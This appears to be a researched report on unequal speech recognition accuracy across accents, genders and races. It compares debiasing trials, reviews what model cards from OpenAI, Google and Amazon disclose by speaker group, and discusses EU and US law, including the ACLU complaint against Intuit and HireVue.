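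| Training on Fair-Speech | Gender gap, Fair-Speech | Men's WER, Fair-Speech | Men's WER, EdAcc | Men's WER, CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 points | 15.2% | 31.3% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary | 3.2 points | 8.4% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 4.4 points | 10.1% | 29.1% | 17.5% |
| Converted voices as extra data | 4.5 points | 9.9% | 29.5% | 18.7% |
| Contrastive, low weight | 4.1 points | 9.3% | 37.7% | 43.1% |
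| Contrastive, high weight | 4.5 points | 10.1% | 29.1% | 20.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the smallest gap and the fewest errors on Fair-Speech but doubled men's WER in the clinical interviews. On the EdAcc conversations, low-weight contrastive training worsened results for both men and women, and the gender gap fell from 2.2 points to 0.9 only because women's results worsened more. A company that tested only on Fair-Speech, or measured only the gap, could therefore release a less accurate product and describe it as fairer.

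ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that high-weight contrastive training generalizes better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the two recognizers that did badly on other speech were trained at a learning rate 100 times that of the other three. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, so a high rate could have erased much of what the model had learned earlier. High-weight contrastive training also did no better overall than balancing men and women, so this trial gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

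### Adapters for accents and individual speakers

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, training a rank-32 LoRA adapter means adjusting 64,000 numbers instead of a million. A company can therefore store one large recognizer and many adapters.

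*Beyond WER* describes such a system for a speech language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Its developers trained one adapter for each of three regions and a fourth for speakers from everywhere else, so that learning one accent would not interfere with learning another. The training speech came from a product's records. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the reference transcripts, and people checked 750 of them. If Gemini mistranscribes speech in a particular accent, the adapter may learn those errors.

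A regional system also has to choose an adapter for each speaker, and Amazon's trial with ZIP codes suggested that location is a poor guide. *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) avoids this choice by using the same six small adapters for all accents. The adapters are for sounds produced in different ways, such as the "t" type and the "s" type, and the system selects among them for each short slice of audio. On an accent missing from the training data, it made 12.3% fewer errors than a single LoRA adapter, equivalent to an error rate of about 17.5% instead of 20%.

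Using a single adapter for all speakers can widen the relative gap between groups. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, a LoRA adapter cut overall WER on Fair-Speech from 21.6% to 17.7%, but it helped the best-served groups most. The ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' WER rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

The same technique could serve an age group, but it may not help children much. In Herron and colleagues' encoder experiments, classifiers trained only on children were no better at recognizing children's speech sounds. An adapter for one person is more promising, given Project Euphonia's success with personal recognizers.

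### Changes made while the system is in use

A company that can't retrain its recognizer can still change the audio that goes into it. For example, software could convert a speaker's accent to a mainstream one before the audio reaches the recognizer. No published trial seems to have measured whether this reduces errors for these speakers.

Accent conversion may not help, because the software has to identify which vowel the speaker meant before it can replace an unfamiliar vowel with a standard one, and this is the same task the recognizer fails at. If the software picks the wrong vowel, the recognizer receives a clear recording of the wrong word. Conversion also adds delay and leaves dialect grammar unchanged.

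A more basic objection to accent conversion is that it adapts the speaker to the machine. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that systematic misrecognition of some varieties of speech is a form of disrespect that compounds historical injustice. Lin and colleagues draw on this work to criticize systems that require "acoustic assimilation" and treat other ways of speaking as deviations to correct. Accent conversion would build that requirement into the product, and a company that relied on it would have less reason to improve the recognizer.

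As a stopgap, though, conversion could work with a recognizer that the company rents and can't alter. It would also spare users from putting on a "white voice" themselves, and they would not have to hear the converted version. If conversion were shown to reduce errors, offering it as an option until a better recognizer was ready seems preferable to leaving people with a product that misrecognizes their speech.

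*Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) adds a learned accent direction to a model's internal vectors while it processes speech, leaving the speaker's voice unchanged. Developers usually calculate such a direction as the average difference between the model's vectors for two kinds of input. Unlike projection, adding the same amount to every vector keeps the vectors for "zip" and "sip" the same distance apart. Steering might therefore help when an accent shifts sounds consistently, but it can't bring widely scattered sounds closer together.

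The best results for a change that needs no retraining are still those from Apple's work on stuttering.

### Comparing the trials

The table gives one result from each of the main trials, before and after the change. ElGhazaly and colleagues' figures start from Whisper without fine-tuning, so they include the ordinary benefit of training on similar speech. Bartelds and colleagues counted character errors instead of word errors, and their gap is between the worst-served language and the average.

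| Trial | Model | Error rate, worst-served group | Gap in points | Effect on others | Group labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC-DRO, Bartelds and colleagues | MMS | Japanese: 90.0% to 57.5% | 64.0 to 33.2 | Other five languages: 13.2% to 17.7% | Yes |
| Combined objective, Swain and colleagues | Whisper large | – | 30.1 to 30.8 | Average of all accents: 26.7% to 24.1% | Yes |
| Adversarial and contrastive, Kim and colleagues | Small Conformer | Black speakers: 8.9% to 9.5% | 4.7 to 4.7 | Worse for five of six other groups | Yes |
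| Projection, Parekh | Wav2Vec2-base | Indian accents: 40.7% to 41.0% | 21.3 to 21.7 | American accents: 19.4% to 19.3% | Yes, to find the directions |
| Contrastive, high weight, ElGhazaly and colleagues | Whisper-small | Men: 15.2% to 10.1% | 8.2 to 4.5 | Women: 7.1% to 5.6% | Yes |

CTC-DRO has the strongest evidence of improving on ordinary training for the worst-served group, but in this example the improvement came with worse results for the other languages. The attempts to remove group information did not reduce the worst-served group's errors.

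All five methods require a group label, or at least a gender label, for each training speaker. Jahan, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Towards Fair Speech Recognition* by clustering similar voices and treating the clusters as groups. They combined adversarial training with extra weight for some recordings, and report significantly better racial fairness in three recognizers, including Whisper-small. However, a better fairness score can come with more errors for Black speakers, as the FairASR results show.

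Few of these methods have been tested on current speech foundation models. CTC-DRO, projection and FairASR were tested on older or smaller models. Several trials used Whisper, which remains common in products but is no longer among the most accurate recognizers. Adapters have come closest to a test on a current model, in the regional system built on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The gains may be smaller on stronger models. In the trial with 26 accents, the combined objective lowered average WER by 7.9 points more than ordinary fine-tuning in the smallest version of Whisper, but by only 2.6 points more in the largest.

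## What model developers disclose and what the law requires

Companies that add captions or a spoken assistant to a product often use a speech model that another company trained. They rely largely on the developer's model card or system card, which describes the model's training, testing and known weaknesses, to learn how well it works for different speakers. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published cards for new voice models but included no error rates by accent, gender or age. No EU or US federal law clearly requires such figures for an ordinary voice assistant.

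### What responsible practice would involve

A responsible developer would measure results by group before release and publish them. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate together with a relative measure. The developer would also list the accents and languages it tested, because the phrase "tested across accents" is of little use to a company with Ugandan customers if no Ugandans took part. Metzger and colleagues found that most developers' evaluations ignore accents.

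The documentation would also cover whose speech the developer trained on and whether those people consented. Lin and colleagues treat governance, including how developers collect and use speech, as one of three strands of fairness research.

Koenecke, who led the 2020 audit, told Axios that speech models need continual testing across dialects and accents, and that adding data once isn't enough. In the same article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, said companies should have to prove that they comply with existing laws.

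Finally, the developer would tell companies that build on the model which speakers it serves poorly, as OpenAI does in general terms for Whisper. Users would also have a way to report failures to someone who can fix them. The argument for this comes mostly from experience. For example, an Intuit employee alleges that she told her supervisors that software was misrecognizing her speech, and that they said nothing could be done.

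These steps cost little by the standards of large developers. By the formula from Herron and colleagues, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 140 speakers per group, so a test of 20 accents would need about 2,800 people. A test of that size would strain a start-up, but a company that trains on millions of hours of speech could afford it.

### Early disclosures from OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledges in its model card for *Whisper*, first released in 2022, that accuracy differs by accent and dialect and that error rates may be higher for some genders, races and ages. It adds that these differences may have economic consequences. The card gives no figures by group and refers readers to a research paper for the full results.

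OpenAI also "strongly" recommends that companies test Whisper in its intended setting before deploying it, and advises against using it for high-risk decisions. These warnings are useful, but each company must still find out for itself which customers will have trouble. The large-v3 version was trained on 1 million hours of audio with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, but readers can't tell from the model card who was speaking.

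OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test for unequal performance across voices. OpenAI had trained the model on a diverse set of voices so that it would respond consistently to all of them. The company used its own synthesizer to read test questions in 27 English voices, based on samples from men and women from many countries, and compared the results with those for three of its standard voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 voices. Its refusals of unsafe requests did not vary by voice.

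The result is reassuring only about the average across 27 voices, which can hide a serious problem with a few of them. If the model scored 15 points lower on two voices and the same on the other 25, the average would fall by only 1.1 points. OpenAI's description also doesn't name any accents. The synthetic copies may have milder accents than the original speakers, which is also a likely problem in later research with cloned voices.

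OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits such as intelligence or occupation from a voice, and to hedge when asked about an accent. The share of appropriate responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% at release. This test only covers questions about the speaker, so a model could pass it and still give stereotyped answers to other requests.

### The cards of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, which can listen and speak at the same time, as the default voice models for paid and free ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) concentrates on whether the models respond safely, for example to sexual requests or to users who are becoming emotionally dependent. Testers also tried voices that sounded like children's. The card doesn't include a comparison of voices like the one from 2024, so it discloses less about unequal performance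 than the older model's card. OpenAI may have run such a comparison without publishing it.

OpenAI used recordings in its safety tests from users who had agreed to share them, after taking steps to remove personal details. Removing these details protects users but presumably makes it harder to sort the results by accent or age. A separate group of paid speakers who state their own background would avoid this conflict.

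Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports scores on three benchmarks, none broken down by speaker group. One benchmark partly tests whether a model can identify accents, which is different from working equally well for people who have them. Flash Live is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and its model card refers readers to that model's card for training data and known limitations. Outsiders have since supplied some of the missing results. Shamsaie and Modarressi, for example, found that Flash Live was less accurate with foreign accents than with an American one. Their test used synthetic voices, so Google could easily have run a similar one.

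The only relevant warning in Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), is that the translation model may struggle to detect the language of people with non-native accents. The card lists hallucinations and delays as limitations of the two transcription models but doesn't mention accents for them. It refers to separate pages for evaluation results.

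Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes the model as "seamlessly handling regional accents and diverse dialects". Google DeepMind's product page, *AI transcription*, says the model handles regional accents in six languages, including English, Turkish and Japanese, but doesn't name the accents. Google gives only average error rates, such as a word error rate (WER) of 2.6% on recorded speech. That average could mean a WER of 1.7% for nine-tenths of the speech and 10.7% for the rest. The model already powers a dictation feature in Google's Android keyboard and is due to reach Chrome.

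Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a later card, for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on September 24, 2026, so the company's disclosures may have changed.

Amazon reports that it tested Nova Sonic, a spoken model released in 2025, on speech with a variety of accents and speaking styles. Its launch announcement calls it critical to measure WER across dialects and accents, then gives the model's result on Multilingual LibriSpeech, which contains audiobooks rather than everyday speech. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the successor, Nova 2 Sonic, as more robust to different accents, but that description doesn't specify which accents improved or by how much. AWS's document *Amazon Nova 2 Sonic* refers developers to a separate service card for more on performance.

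Meta has published results by demographic group in the research paper that introduced the Fair-Speech recordings. Those figures don't describe a current product, but anyone can use the recordings to repeat the test, which a model card alone doesn't allow.

| Model | Comparison of speaker groups on the card | Warning about unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | None; refers to a paper | Accent, dialect, gender, race and age |
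| GPT-4o (2024) | 27 varied voices, pooled, against 3 standard voices | Describes accent as a risk |
| GPT-Live-1 (2026) | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (2026) | None | None; refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (2026) | None; refers to evaluation pages | Non-native accents, for translation only |

### Several companies, one product

In September 2026, OpenAI began letting other companies build on GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives the example of Yelp, whose software uses the model to answer calls about restaurant reservations and food orders. Companies can connect GPT-Live-1 to another model, including one from a different developer, for reasoning and actions such as making a booking.

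If such a system keeps misunderstanding callers with a particular accent, each company has only part of the evidence. OpenAI knows what speech it used for training but may not learn whether a caller got the table they asked for. Yelp can see which calls fail, but not whether the training data included people who sound like those callers. The restaurant may notice only that fewer of these callers book tables. The caller has probably never agreed to use an OpenAI product and may not know whom to contact.

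Lin and colleagues describe three ways that bias enters a speech system, and they suggest different people to hold responsible. A system can absorb existing prejudice, for example from transcripts that treat standard English as correct. Engineers can introduce bias through design choices that seem neutral. Bias can also emerge only after a system is deployed, as when a model trained on people reading aloud is used on spontaneous speech. The model's developer is best placed to address the first and often the second, but can't foresee every setting in which others will use the model.

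It would be sensible for the developer to test a wide range of accents once on behalf of all its customers, and for the product company to test the finished system with its own vocabulary and audio quality. The product company would also collect complaints and report recurring failures to the developer. GPT-Live-1 should make this easier than some direct speech models do, because it supplies transcripts with its replies. A company can use them to check whether a failed call began with a recognition error.

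Most of the results companies currently share are averages. According to OpenAI, the language-learning company Speak reported that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier systems did. Fewer interruptions could greatly help people who stutter, but an average across learners doesn't show whether they benefited.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is stricter about emotion recognition than about speech recognition, partly because of doubts about whether emotion recognition works. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, including the voice, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call center from using voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but not its customers'.

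The ban also does not cover a chatbot that someone uses at home. For emotion recognition outside the banned settings, the Act has a transparency rule, in effect since August 2026, that requires anyone who deploys such a system to inform the people exposed to it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that softens its replies when a user sounds upset but never produces an emotion label, because the Act's definition depends on whether inferring emotions is a purpose of the system.

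The EU AI Act classifies permitted uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, along with software for selecting job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, tell customers how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. The second duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring results by group. Both duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers moved that year to postpone them to December 2027.

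Dictation, captions and voice assistants are not on the high-risk list unless a company uses them for a listed purpose, such as hiring. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose AI models to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. A spoken chatbot's underlying model normally falls under these rules. But the Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech, even if they were trained with a lot of computing power or are used in many products. Where the rules do apply, they don't specifically require developers to disclose error rates by accent.

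### Accessibility law

Accessibility laws mostly protect people with disabilities by requiring another way to use a product. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers consumer computers and smartphones, among other things. Covered products that use speech for control must also offer an alternative. A phone whose assistant can't understand someone with dysarthria can comply by letting that person type. The Act's list of products doesn't mention smart speakers, so whether it covers one may depend on what else the device does, such as making calls.

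In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act similarly requires speech-controlled technology to have at least one mode that works without speech, but the rule applies only to technology that federal agencies buy or use.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to businesses open to the public, though courts disagree about whether that includes businesses with no physical premises. It clearly covers restaurants, so customers who stutter might have a claim against a restaurant that answered its phone only with an AI system that couldn't understand them, even if a second company had built the system and a third had trained the model.

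Requiring an alternative to voice input is valuable, but it is a lower standard than requiring equal performance. A person who has to type while cooking isn't getting the same service as someone who can set a timer by voice. These laws also don't cover regional or foreign accents, because an accent is not a disability.

### US civil rights law

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race) and disparate impact (using a seemingly neutral practice that harms one group more than another). Unequal speech recognition usually looks like disparate impact, since few developers intend their systems to work worse for Black speakers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows disparate impact claims in employment. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

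In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, later moved to close cases based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. None of this changed Title VII, so workers can still sue, but they have to find lawyers and evidence with little federal help. State law can also provide some protection. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

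Consumers have weaker protection. Title II of the same 1964 law covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, not the quality of a device someone uses at home. Another federal law, Section 1981, guarantees people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts, including purchases, but plaintiffs have to prove intentional discrimination. A dictation app that makes twice as many errors for Black customers would probably not violate either law on that fact alone.

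| Rule | Does it reach a consumer voice assistant? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU emotion recognition ban | Not in home use | No emotion inference at work or in education |
| EU transparency duty | Yes, if the assistant counts as emotion recognition | Notice to users |
| EU general-purpose model rules | Indirectly, through the developer of the underlying model | Information for companies building on it |
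| European Accessibility Act | On phones and computers; less clear for smart speakers | An alternative to speech |
| Title VII and the ADA's employment rules | No | No unjustified exclusion of protected groups from jobs |
| Section 1981 | Possibly | No intentional racial discrimination in contracts |

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The best-known legal complaint about unequal speech recognition concerns a promotion at Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it in March 2025 on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked there seasonally, as Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reported. According to the National Law Review, the ACLU filed the complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. Both are government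 agencies rather than courts, so the complaint is not a lawsuit, though some coverage calls it one.

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had spent three seasons helping to lead a team of about 400 tax associates and had earned a bonus every year. In 2024, her manager encouraged her to apply for the next position up. Intuit required a video interview on a platform from HireVue, a hiring software company. D.K. asked for a human captioner because some of the platform's spoken content lacked subtitles, but Intuit didn't provide one. Intuit rejected her, gave her feedback focused on her communication style and advised her to "practice active listening".

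The claim that software misrecognized D.K.'s interview answers is an inference. The ACLU points out that HireVue's platform can transcribe and score answers automatically, and cites a study in which recognizers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. But the study tested other recognizers, and the employer may not have used automatic transcription or scoring. D.K.'s transcript and score would be much better evidence. The evidence for the race claim is also indirect. The Pacific Northwest audit found more errors for Yakama speakers than for White speakers, but it was very small, and a Pawnee woman with a deaf accent may sound quite different from the Yakama speakers.

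The complaint gives more direct evidence from an earlier episode, when Intuit used software to measure how closely employees followed scripts on customer calls. D.K. scored poorly, although customers rated her well. The ACLU alleges that she learned in a meeting with her manager that the software was misrecognizing her words because of her accent. Her supervisors said they couldn't make the measure more accurate, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. If this account is right, Intuit knew the software was misjudging her when it moved her.

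HireVue has denied the allegations, according to the New England Biz Law Update (2025). Its chief science officer, Mike Hudy, separately told Axios that its assessments help ensure employers judge candidates only on job-related skills. His statement doesn't address the ACLU's argument, because a system that scores everyone by the same criteria can still be unfair if it works from inaccurate transcripts of some people's answers. Neither agency seems to have announced a decision.

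D.K.'s disability claims may be less exposed than her race claim to the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. As Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* explains, a central disability claim is that Intuit refused the captioning she needed, which doesn't depend on group statistics. Her race claim, under Title VII, relies on speech recognizers' tendency to misinterpret non-white speakers with accents.

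The case also tests whether a software vendor shares responsibility with its customer. The ACLU argues that HireVue is liable as an employment agency, as an agent of the employer and as a company that controls access to jobs. The agent argument has some support from *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge ruled in 2024 that job applicants could pursue discrimination claims against a vendor of application-screening software as the employers' agent. That argument is harder to extend to a company that supplied a general-purpose speech model but played no part in screening applicants.

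### Claims about consumer products

No US court seems to have ruled on whether a company breaks the law by selling a voice assistant that understands some racial or accent groups less well than others. One likely reason is that consumer civil rights law is weak. The loss to each customer is also small, and a customer who gets a wrong answer rarely knows whether the assistant works better for other people.

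Consumer protection law may be more promising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, so a company that promised equal accuracy across accents without evidence would risk legal action. A vaguer claim, such as "more robust", would be harder to challenge. The FTC can also act against unfair practices. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. But a false accusation in a shop is a much more serious injury than a mistranscribed message, so the case may not help people whose dictation works badly.

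Customers have had more success with privacy claims than with bias claims. In 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake. The customers didn't have to show that Siri worked worse for some groups than others.
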